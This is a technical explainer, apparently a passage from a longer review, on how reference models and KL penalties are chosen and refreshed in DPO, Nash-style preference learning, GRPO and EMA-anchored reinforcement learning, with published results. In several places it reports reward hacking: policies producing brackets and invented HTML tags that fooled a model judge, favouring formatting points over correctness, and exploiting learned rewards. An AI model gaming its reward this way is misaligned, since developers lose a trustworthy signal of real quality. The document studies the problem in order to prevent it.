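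In a controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B Base, clipping the reference alone raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 28.8. The full recipe scored 34.7, but it also uses a SimPO-trained reference and a fixed margin that the policy must exceed on every pair. Without the SimPO-trained reference, the score falls to 29.3, so choosing a better reference contributed at least as much as clipping. Since the policy is still initialized from the starting model, the full recipe closely resembles Pre-DPO with clipping added. TR-DPO scored 31.8 in the same study.

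Δ_ref can be negative because the preferred response is longer, even if the reference doesn't misjudge quality. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have lower values. Pan and colleagues found that in UltraFeedback, the shorter response in a pair is on average 46.5% shorter than the other. Many of the "wrong" rankings may therefore just reflect longer preferred answers, in which case HyPO would train the policy to make long answers more probable. On Mistral Instruct, HyPO's lead over DPO was 16.5 points without length control and 3.8 with it, although the other models showed no such difference.

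Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO can amplify the error when the label is wrong and the reference is right. They also report that it maintains or improves performance on all the general tests, but in their own results, all four HyPO models scored below their starting models on GSM8K. Llama 3 Instruct fell from 74.8 to 70.3, compared with 73.5 under DPO. The average over six tests did rise for every model.

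### Keeping or advancing the reference in iterative DPO

In iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses for each round, and people or a reward model label them. Training normally continues from the policy's latest weights, so the main choice is whether to keep the starting model as the reference or replace it with a more recent version of the policy.

Advancing the reference between rounds counts the same preference again each time, as refreshing it does within a run. New data doesn't prevent this, because new annotators tend to share the old ones' preferences, but it does dilute individual labelling mistakes, which reused data would reinforce in every round.

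With a fixed reference, new pairs that resemble those the policy has already learned start with low weights, so each round mostly corrects the policy's remaining errors. Updating the reference each round gives all the new pairs equal starting weights, which helps if earlier rounds stopped well short of their optimum.

### When preferences form a cycle

Using a reward assumes that one score can rank all responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with three equal groups of people. One group prefers answer B to A, another A to C, and the third C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other two comparisons, so its votes on them split evenly. B then beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with two-thirds of the votes, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

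Munos and colleagues therefore train a preference model, which predicts how likely a person is to prefer one response over another. They treat training as a game between two policies and look for its Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. In the example, this policy gives each answer a third of the time.

In practice, each player in the game pays a KL penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalized game has a single equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as the quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics. It satisfies

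$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y\succ\pi)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where P(y ≻ π) is the chance that response y beats a response from π. This is the DPO optimum with a win rate in place of the reward. At the equilibrium that the developer actually wants, all three answers win exactly half the time, so the exponential factor is the same for each and the formula reduces to π = π_ref. The penalized game can therefore have the right equilibrium only if the reference is already there.

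Solving a series of penalized games and updating the reference after each one avoids this problem. The table tracks the three answers from an uneven starting model, with β = 0.1. The last column is the KL divergence of the policy from the even mixture.

| Games solved | A | B | C | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
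| 2 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

With a fixed reference, training would stop at the row for one game. Every change in the policy's mixture changes which answers win, so the policy spirals inwards and the β/k rule for repeated refreshes doesn't apply. A lower β would bring the fixed-reference equilibrium closer to the even mixture, but Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, point out that weaker penalties slow convergence. They prove that each solved game brings the reference strictly closer to an equilibrium of the unpenalized game until it reaches one.

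The timing of the updates also matters. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) updates the reference only when training on the penalized game yields no further progress, and compares this rule with earlier iterative methods.

| Method | Reference | Result when preferences cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO, SPPO | Latest policy, at every iteration | The policy never settles; only the average of all iterations converges |
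| Nash-MD, INPO | Fixed | The policy settles at the penalized equilibrium |
| COMAL, magnetic preference optimization | Advances after each penalized game | The policy settles at the unpenalized equilibrium |

An average of many iterations is of little use to a developer, who would have to run all those language models at once. In the *COMAL* experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for up to 42 iterations won more than half of its comparisons against models trained with DPO, iterative IPO and INPO.

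Magnetic preference optimization updates the reference after a set number of iterations because it can't detect when a real language model has reached equilibrium. Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for safety in three rounds, each with new prompts. GPT-4o preferred the result to the starting model in 51.8% of comparisons after the first round, 69.9% after the second and 79.5% after the third. Most of the remaining comparisons in the first two rounds were ties. Keeping the reference fixed throughout gave clearly worse results, though a lower β might have closed some of the gap.

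Four rounds of preference training did little harm to the general abilities of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0, though its score on a test of multistep reasoning fell from 42.3 to 40.9. But the equilibrium guarantee applies only to the preference model's preferences, so training can favor text that the preference model overrates.

### What decides the choice

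The case for advancing the reference is strongest when there are new labels on the latest policy's own responses, because these can expose faults that the last round introduced. If the preference pairs are reused, advancing the reference mostly applies the same preferences again. Pre-DPO is the better-supported option for reused pairs, but it needs a new search for β and a comparison with a second ordinary epoch.

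A candidate reference should first write better responses than the starting model, judged by something other than the score it was trained on. If the candidate comes from another model family, a small trial is still worth running, because using Mistral Instruct v0.2 as the reference helped one policy and harmed the other in Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiments.

The choice of β depends on how much drift a developer can accept, and β should increase with the number of rounds if the developer updates the reference between them. If the starting model has safety behaviour or skills that the preference data doesn't cover, it is safer to keep that model as the reference, or to update the reference but keep a second penalty for drifting from the starting model.

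## Refreshing the reference in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on its own new responses whether or not the reference is refreshed, so a refresh changes only the penalty. Several well-known reasoning models were trained with refreshes, but their developers published no test of what the refreshes contributed. Ackermann and colleagues tested this and found large gains on summarization but almost none on general instructions.

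### The procedure in PPO and GRPO

Many developers of reasoning models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value function. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A refresh works in much the same way under either algorithm:

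1. Train against the current reference until the trigger, which can be a step count, a stalled score or a new reward model.
2. Choose the weights to copy. These are normally the latest policy's, but after a drop in scores an earlier checkpoint is safer, because the latest policy already contains the fault.
3. Overwrite the reference, decide whether to clear the optimizer state, and continue.

Adam's optimizer state consists of running averages of recent gradients and their squares. Clearing it removes momentum left over from the old penalty, though that momentum would fade within a few dozen steps anyway. Clearing has a bigger effect on step size, because Adam's first step afterward moves every weight by the full learning rate, which is usually several times a typical step late in training. A developer who clears the state should therefore warm the learning rate up again.

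In PPO, a refresh also makes the value function temporarily inaccurate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly in the loss. PPO's value function therefore learns to predict rewards with the penalty subtracted. A refresh suddenly removes the penalty, so ordinary responses earn more reward than predicted until the value function adjusts.

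### What GRPO's penalty does

GRPO's way of computing the penalty also changes what refreshes do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, estimates the KL divergence from each sampled token as

$$u-\log u-1,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

Differentiating this gives a push of β(u − 1) on the token's log-probability. If the policy makes the token more probable than the reference does, u is below 1 and the downward push is always weaker than β. If the policy makes it much less probable, u is large and the upward push can be very strong.

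Averaged over the policy's samples, these pushes reduce KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which is the divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the RLHF objective. Treating a response as a single choice, as in the earlier derivations, the optimum becomes

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For rewards between 0 and 1, no response ends up below β/(1 + β) of its reference probability. At β = 0.001 that floor is about a thousandth. Under the usual divergence it could be as low as e^(−1000), so a small β in GRPO protects rare responses far better than the same β would in the RLHF objective, provided the policy still samples them occasionally.

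The β/k rule for repeated refreshes then no longer holds exactly. For a model that starts out giving a right answer (reward 1) half the time and a wrong one (reward 0) the other half, a single run at β = 0.06 ends with 2.9% wrong answers, while five stages at β = 0.3, which the rule treats as equivalent, end with 0.04%. Each refresh lowers the floor on the wrong answer's probability, so with this loss refreshes loosen the constraint more than the rule predicts.

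### Choosing the trigger

The simplest approach is to refresh the reference at a fixed interval. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The run lasted 10,400 steps at β = 0.001, long enough for 25 refreshes before the end. The policy generated a new batch of responses every 16 steps, so each reference was used for 25 batches. DeepSeek explained that a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that periodic updates balance exploration against stability.

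Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek ran no comparison with a fixed reference. Other changes also mattered, since the score jumped around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length.

The same run also shows a drawback, language drift. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Once the policy had started writing this way, the next refresh copied the behavior into the reference, and the penalty no longer discouraged it. A fixed reference might not have prevented the mixing either, given such a small β. For the full DeepSeek-R1 model, DeepSeek kept the 400-step interval but first fine-tuned on readable examples, then added a reward for reasoning in the target language. This reward slightly lowered performance.

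*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* also refreshes the reference at a fixed interval, but does so to keep it near the current policy and slow the policy's change. The reward favours short reasoning, and a policy that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

Another option is to refresh the reference whenever the reward model changes. In each round of the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the current policy writes responses for new reward-model training data, the old reward model trains further on a mixture that includes 10% of earlier data, and the current policy becomes the reference. This trigger is best justified when the reward is a learned model, because training on the current policy's responses shifts the region where the reward model's scores are reliable, and the reference should move with it.

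Two rounds of training improved a seven-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and MATH, with most of the gain in the first. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of refreshing the reference from that of the new reward model. The labels were easy to produce because a program could check the answers. A developer who relies on human judgements would have to collect new ones for every round.

| Source | Trigger | β | What else changes |
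|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Every 400 steps | 0.001 | Nothing |
| *DeepSeekMath* | New reward model | 0.04 | Reward model |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Validation scores fall or level off | 0.0001 | Optimizer state, and often data or settings |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Every 200 steps | 0.2 to 0.5 | Nothing |

The values of β aren't strictly comparable, because the rewards have different scales. Even so, only the penalty in the last row resembles the strong one that Huang and colleagues recommend when refreshing the reference.

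### Kimi's implicit refresh

The developers of the Kimi models refresh without storing a separate reference. Huang and colleagues describe their objective as a squared loss that fits log-probability ratios to rewards. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y)-b(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round and b(x) is a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. This is the identity behind DPO turned into a regression, with b(x) standing in for β log Z(x). The reference in the ratio is the policy from the start of the round, so it moves forward with every round.

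Suppose a quarter of the responses to a prompt are right and get reward 1, while the rest get 0. With β = 1, the loss trains the policy to make each right response 2.1 times as probable and each wrong one 0.78 times as probable. The probabilities would then add up to 1.11, so the policy can only approximate these targets. Using the exact normalizer as the baseline makes the target probabilities add up to 1. Huang and colleagues prove that both versions of the loss preserve coverage, under the same simplifying assumptions as their other guarantees.

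### The ProRL runs

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is NVIDIA's recipe for refreshing the reference model when progress stops. The follow-up, *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 automatically scored tasks.

| Run | Change at the start | What happened |
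|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles) | Validation scores rose, then became unstable |
| 2 | Reset, with the same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | The model began repeating answers without stopping |
| 4–5 | Penalty for responses that don't end properly | Scores levelled off |
| 6–7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, and two resets | Scores rose |
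| 8 | Double the context length, 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The final model beat the starting model by an average of 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding, 54.8 on logic puzzles, 25.1 on science and 18.1 on following instructions. Three of these gains are listed elsewhere in the report as 15.7, 25.9 and 22.0.

The gains are hard to interpret. Part of the large improvement on puzzles comes from better formatting, because the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of tag and so failed even simple arithmetic tasks. The validation set that guided the resets also contained parts of five of the final tests, which probably inflates the scores a little. And all the tests come from domains in the training data, so they don't measure whether the model kept its other abilities.

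Run 2 comes closest to isolating the effect of refreshing the reference. When the team extended Run 1 without a reset, its score on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell sharply. In Run 2, which followed a reset but kept the other settings the same, validation scores kept improving. But a reset in this recipe both replaces the reference and clears the optimizer state. The report includes separate experiments on sampling temperature, clipping and the KL penalty, but none that refreshes the reference without clearing the optimizer state, or the reverse.

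The explanation that the KL term comes to dominate the loss also needs qualification. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so the reward part of the loss can be near zero even while it drives learning. The two terms should instead be compared by how strongly they push on each token's probability. At β = 0.0001, the penalty pushes down on a token that has become more probable with a strength of at most 0.0001, while a typical advantage is about 1. The penalty can match the reward only on a token that the policy has made about 10,000 times less probable than the reference did. A few such tokens would also sharply raise the KL estimate, which fits the sudden spikes that the team saw before some resets. A refresh removes the spikes by setting the ratio of reference to policy probability back to 1 for every token. If this explanation is right, the refresh mainly fixes an unstable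 estimate, and a developer could test that by capping the ratio.

### Summarization with a gold reward model

Ackermann and colleagues designed their main experiment to measure true quality. They use the "gold" reward model from the TR-DPO comparison to label pairs of summaries written by the starting model, then train a smaller reward model on those labels. They train the policy against the smaller model and use the gold model to compare the policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

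They trained with a simplified GRPO that makes one update per batch, and refreshed the reference every 200 steps. They tuned β separately for each method. For the Pythia models, they searched values from 0.03 to 0.10 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with refreshes.

| Model | Starting model | Fixed reference | Refreshes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 | +15.9 |
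| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 | +7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 | +16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 | −0.5 |

These are win rates in percent. Three of the four gains are much larger than any gain from TR-DPO in the same study. But the table doesn't show how much results vary between repeated runs. It's also odd that the smaller Pythia model beat the larger one with refreshes. The model with the best fixed-reference result gained nothing, so refreshes may help most where ordinary training leaves a lot of room for improvement.

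### The flat-optimum account

Ackermann and colleagues think refreshes work because they lead the policy to flatter optima. An optimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely lower the proxy reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. They think reward hacking often exploits a sharp peak, such as an odd piece of formatting that happens to raise a judge's score.

The mathematical part of the argument assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. Take two responses within a distance δ of each other, whose true rewards differ by at most Lδ. If the reward model's scores for them differ by more than some larger amount K, the reward model must be wrong about the pair. Let P be the share of such pairs among the policy's responses. The reward model's average error, measured as its excess Bradley–Terry loss, is then at least

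$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P$$

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, this is 0.013. A flat optimum limits P, which removes this source of error.

Under the bound, sharp peaks imply errors, but Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model can also be wrong in a flat region, for instance if it overrates every long summary by a similar amount. Their proof also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, but there is no obvious measure of distance between two pieces of text.

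They therefore looked for the pattern in a real training run of Pythia 1B. They measured sharpness as the largest fall in reward across 32 random perturbations of the weights. After each refresh, the gradient became large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's error on the policy's current summaries all fell. The next stage then began in a region where the reward model was more accurate.

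On this account, training should continue past the plateau, whereas NVIDIA's team treats a plateau as the signal to reset. When Ackermann and colleagues compared reset intervals in runs of 1,500 steps, longer ones generally gave more gold reward for the same KL divergence from the starting model. They chose an interval of 200 steps because 400 took too much computing time.

### Weaker and scheduled penalties

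Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a smaller β could do as well as refreshing the reference. On Pythia 1B, they plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the starting model, and no fixed β in their search matched the run with refreshes. This suggests that refreshes do more than loosen the constraint.

They also tried dividing β by the stage number while keeping the original reference, so that each stage had the same theoretical target as the corresponding refreshed stage. This worked better than a constant β but worse than refreshing the reference. They argue that the refreshed penalty keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, while a weaker penalty towards the starting model doesn't. This explanation concerns the location of the reference, and it could be true even if flatness had no effect.

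The β/k rule does not exactly predict which runs should match in these experiments, because the penalty is in the loss, so it is more useful to compare measured rewards. A run with refreshes at β = 0.3 and a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards at about the step where the rule predicts a match, but the gold reward was clearly higher with refreshes. The refreshed policy therefore wrote better summaries at a similar level of optimization against the proxy. This is the strongest evidence that refreshes do more than loosen the penalty.

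This doesn't establish that flatness is why refreshing helps. One way to check is to favour flat optima directly, through gradient regularization. The method computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to steer towards places where the gradient is small. It needs no KL penalty or reference model. In a side experiment on Pythia 1B and the same summarization task, its best score was 58.4%, below the 62.2% for a fixed KL penalty and far below the 78.1% for refreshes. That experiment used one seed per setting and may have had a different length. But if flatness explained most of the benefit of refreshing, one would expect a method that targets flatness to recover more of it.

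### General instructions

Refreshing the reference no longer had an advantage on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, labeled the preferences and judged the results. Ackermann and colleagues tuned every method and stopped each run early based on its win rate on training prompts.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
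| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Refreshes | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Refreshing the reference was half a point better than a fixed penalty on the smallest model, half a point worse on the middle one, and 3.6 points worse on the largest. Gradient regularization did best on all three.

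The short runs may have put refreshes at a disadvantage. Training lasted at most 500 steps for the smallest and largest models and 1,000 for the middle one. At the default interval of 200 steps, a 500-step run has time for only two refreshes, and early stopping could reduce that number. The refreshed runs also used a β of at least 0.2, compared with at most 0.15 for the fixed penalty, so they began under a tighter constraint and had little time for refreshes to loosen it.

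For the middle model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process with three different starting models and reward models.

| Repetition | Fixed KL penalty | Refreshes | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| Average | 30.4 | 30.6 | 32.6 |

On average, refreshes and a fixed penalty gave almost identical results. Each method's results varied by 12 to 20 points across repetitions, so a small lead in any one repetition means little. Refreshes beat gradient regularization only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, where there was less reward hacking to prevent. This fits poorly with the idea that refreshes help by keeping the reward model accurate, since they should then matter most when it is weak. Three repetitions are too few to settle the question, but the results suggest improving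 a poor reward model before adding refreshes.

### Training without a KL penalty

A developer can also set β to zero, which removes the need to decide when to refresh the reference. Supporters argue that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, that the penalty slows it down, and that a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. Dropping the penalty also frees the memory and computation that the reference would use. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped it, while the Kimi K2 team kept one.

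*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trains models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics and code without a KL penalty, but with some safeguards. Its rewards are rule-based, and it makes exactly one update per batch, so every update uses responses from the current policy.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* argues that dropping the penalty suits models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, while models that can already reason benefit from keeping it. Other models have been trained the opposite way. The AceReason models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, as had the paper's own 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they trained without a penalty, while R1-Zero had no fine-tuning and trained with one. The paper does have direct evidence for a small penalty. Under plain GRPO, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed early in training, and setting β = 0.0001 reduced the collapse. A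 looser clipping rule also helped, and the final recipe used both.

The two camps may differ less than they seem to. With β between 0.0001 and 0.001 and regular refreshes, the penalty is weak on most tokens. It mainly keeps the policy from abandoning options that are still likely under the latest reference.

Without any penalty, the objective does not refer to the starting model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting. If the reward only checks the final answer, a policy that answers every training question correctly receives the maximum reward even if it has lost all its other abilities.

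The amount of harm depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen models on GSM8K, checking the answers with either a program or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answers. The table gives true accuracy in percent.

| Method | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, language-model judge | 1.5B, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
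| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, removing the penalty did not hurt the larger model and helped the smaller one. Ackermann and colleagues had not tuned β for these tasks, and their value of 0.05 is 50 times DeepSeek's, so a lighter penalty might have done better. With a judge, the larger model without a penalty fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The judge's scores rose sharply in the runs without a penalty because it mistakenly gave high scores to the strings of brackets and invented HTML tags that the policy produced.

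DeepSeek also found that longer training on learned preference rewards led to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage. It avoided learned rewards altogether for reasoning tasks.

A program can also reward the wrong thing. In the GSM8K experiments, a response could earn up to three points for formatting but only two for being correct, and the unregularized policy concentrated on the formatting. On MATH, the developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no penalty. Its accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest group kept rising, from 87.0% to 87.9%. The overall score doesn't show the decline on hard questions, so a developer would notice it only by tracking easy and hard questions separately.

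## Using a moving average as the reference

With periodic refreshes, the developer has to choose when to update the reference, and the penalty for diverging from it drops to zero each time. A reference that is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights instead moves slightly at every update, and some penalty remains throughout the run. This slows the policy's movement without limiting how far it can eventually get from its starting point. In the clearest test on language models, an EMA reference improved on a fixed one by a few points, while a new way of computing the penalty contributed about twice as much.

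### From decay to a time span

Training with an EMA anchor has four steps:

1. Copy the starting model into both the policy and the reference.
2. Generate responses, score them, and update the policy with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference.
3. Move the reference towards the policy: θ_ref ← ηθ_ref + (1 − η)θ.
4. Return to step 2.

Unlike the average in Elastic Reset, the anchor needs no extra memory, because it takes the place of the stored reference.

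The policy from j updates ago has a weight of about (1 − η)η^j in the average, so the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − η) updates. That is 10 updates for η = 0.9, 100 for η = 0.99 and 1,000 for η = 0.999.

The average can be updated less often than the policy. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, recommend η = 0.99 but update the average only once every 10 steps, a practice they take from deep Q-learning, an older method for training game-playing agents. Their reference therefore averages over about 1,000 steps, and after 500 steps the starting model still makes up about 60% of it. At the other extreme, TR-DPO's soft updates average over less than two steps.

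### The speed limit

Zhang and Ba analyse what happens when training keeps pushing the policy's weights in one direction. Let g be the strength of that push from the reward, μ the learning rate, and δ the gap between the policy and the reference in that direction. The curvature λ measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small change in the weights. For a small gap, the KL divergence is about λδ²/2, whichever of the two models comes first in it, and the penalty pulls the policy back with strength βλδ. One training step therefore moves the policy by

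$$\mu g-\mu\beta\lambda\,\delta$$

Meanwhile the reference closes a fraction 1 − η of the gap, which leaves

$$\delta_{\text{new}}=(\eta-\mu\beta\lambda)\,\delta+\mu g$$

At the start the gap is zero and the policy moves at its full speed, μg. The gap then widens and the pull grows until the two balance. Setting δ_new equal to δ gives the steady gap:

$$\delta^*=\frac{\mu g}{1-\eta+\mu\beta\lambda}$$

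From then on, the policy and the reference move at the same speed. Since the reference covers a fraction 1 − η of the gap at each update, that speed is

$$v=(1-\eta)\,\delta^*=\mu g\cdot\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\mu\beta\lambda}$$

The fraction at the end is the policy's speed relative to its unpenalized speed. With η = 0.99, it is one half when μβλ = 0.01 and one tenth when μβλ = 0.09. A fixed reference has η = 1, which makes the fraction zero, and the policy stops at a distance of g/(βλ) from the starting model.

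The table gives speeds as a share of the unpenalized speed. The last column gives the fixed reference's stopping distance, measured in unpenalized steps.

| μβλ | Speed, η = 0.99 at every step | Speed, η = 0.99 every 10 steps | Stopping distance with a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 9% | 100 |
| 0.09 | 10% | 1% | 11 |

The anchor slows the policy most in directions where small weight changes alter its output a lot. Where μβλ is much larger than 1 − η, the policy's speed is close to (1 − η)g/(βλ), which doesn't depend on the learning rate. Every 1/(1 − η) steps, the policy moves about g/(βλ), the distance at which a fixed reference would have stopped it permanently.

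A moving-average reference acts more like drag than a speed limit, because a push twice as strong still moves the policy twice as fast. It slows good and bad changes alike. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, the policy drifts steadily towards long answers and the reference follows. A push that reverses direction at every step meets almost no resistance, because the gap between the policy and the reference has no time to build up. Averaging therefore does little to smooth the policy, even though it smooths the reference.

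Once the gap between the policy and the reference is steady, the logged KL divergence stays constant while the policy keeps drifting. With η = 0.99 at every step, the policy after 1,000 steps is about ten times as far from the starting model as it is from the reference. KL grows with the square of distance in this approximation, so the divergence from the starting model is roughly 100 times the logged value.

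### When the gap is stable

The gap settles only if the multiplier η − μβλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires

$$\mu\beta\lambda<1+\eta$$

At η = 0.99, the gap settles smoothly as long as μβλ is at most 0.99. Between 0.99 and 1.99, the gap overshoots in alternating directions before settling, and above 1.99 the swings grow. The condition has to hold in the direction with the highest curvature. Zhang and Ba point out that a developer can put an upper bound on that curvature by averaging the squared length of the gradient of a response's log-probability.

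The stability condition concerns only the gap between the policy and the reference, so a run can meet it by a wide margin while the policy keeps moving further from the starting model.

The derivation assumes plain gradient steps and treats g and λ as constant over the period. In real training, the push varies from batch to batch and weakens as the policy improves. The experiments also used Adam, so putting the published settings directly into the formula is misleading. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.001, the formula would allow a curvature of almost two billion, but Adam's effective learning rate can be thousands of times higher when gradients are small. The formula is more useful for predicting the effect of a change. For example, a developer who lengthens the average should expect slower drift and a higher logged KL at the same β.

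### Questions with a search engine

Zhang and Ba changed the penalty as well as the reference, so their headline results combine two effects. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that the exact KL divergence over whole responses can't be computed because there are too many possible responses, so training has to estimate it. GRPO's estimate uses only the token the policy sampled at each position. Zhang and Ba instead use top-k KL, which compares the policy and the reference exactly on the 32 most probable tokens and samples one more token to represent the rest, so the policy learns from many probabilities at each position.

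The main experiment trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. The training questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The table gives accuracy in percent. "RLHF direction" means the divergence in the usual RLHF objective, and "GRPO direction" means the reverse divergence, which GRPO's penalty reduces.

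| Training | HotpotQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| GRPO with a fixed reference | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| EMA anchor, GRPO's estimate | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| EMA anchor, top-k, RLHF direction | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| The same with a push towards less likely tokens | 45.6 | 42.5 |
| EMA anchor, top-k, GRPO direction | 45.8 | 42.3 |

On HotpotQA, the full method beat GRPO by 16.1 points, and the anchor alone beat it by 4.8. Averaged over the seven tests, the full method gained 11.1 points and the anchor alone gained 3.6. The anchor improved all seven scores, by 0.3 to 6.6 points. Zhang and Ba also varied η with the top-k penalty in place, and η = 0.99 again beat a fixed reference. The anchor therefore seems to help under either estimate, though the table gives only one score per method, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary across runs.

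Much of the remaining gain may come from keeping the policy's output varied. In the RLHF direction, top-k KL added only 1.6 points to the average. A term that moves probability from the 32 favoured tokens to the others added another 6.1. The GRPO direction kept the output more varied for most of training, and the same term made almost no difference. The run in the last row also used half the learning rate of the others, which could explain some of its lead.

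### Mathematics and repeated attempts

For mathematics, Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. They used about 40,000 problems.

| Test | Starting model | GRPO | EMA Policy Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| Minerva | 25.6 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
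| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6 | 50.8 | 53.9 |

The average rose from 50.3 under GRPO to 52.8. It is unclear how much of this increase is due to the anchor. The abstract attributes the OlympiadBench gain to the anchor and top-k KL together, while the results section attributes it to the anchor alone.

The paper also measures pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts at a problem is correct. Reinforcement learning often improves the first attempt while making the attempts more alike. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@16 of 99.7%, while a model that always solves the same 30% of problems and never the others has a pass@16 of 30%, even though both are equally accurate on a single attempt. With the EMA anchor, both pass@1 and pass@16 were higher than with GRPO, so first attempts improved without a loss of variety relative to GRPO.

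Zhang and Ba found that training all the weights without a KL penalty led to collapse, and that a small β prevented it. This supports NVIDIA's argument in *Scaling Up RL* for a small penalty, although the AceReason models were trained successfully without one.

### WARP

The EMA anchor had already appeared in a larger procedure from Google DeepMind. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined it with merging several policies and then moving the result part of the way back to the start. Each iteration has three stages:

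1. Train two or more policies separately from the same weights, each against its own moving average. The runs see the prompts in different orders.
2. Merge the trained policies into one.
3. Keep 30% of the merged policy's movement in this iteration and undo the rest. Use the result as the starting point for the next iteration.

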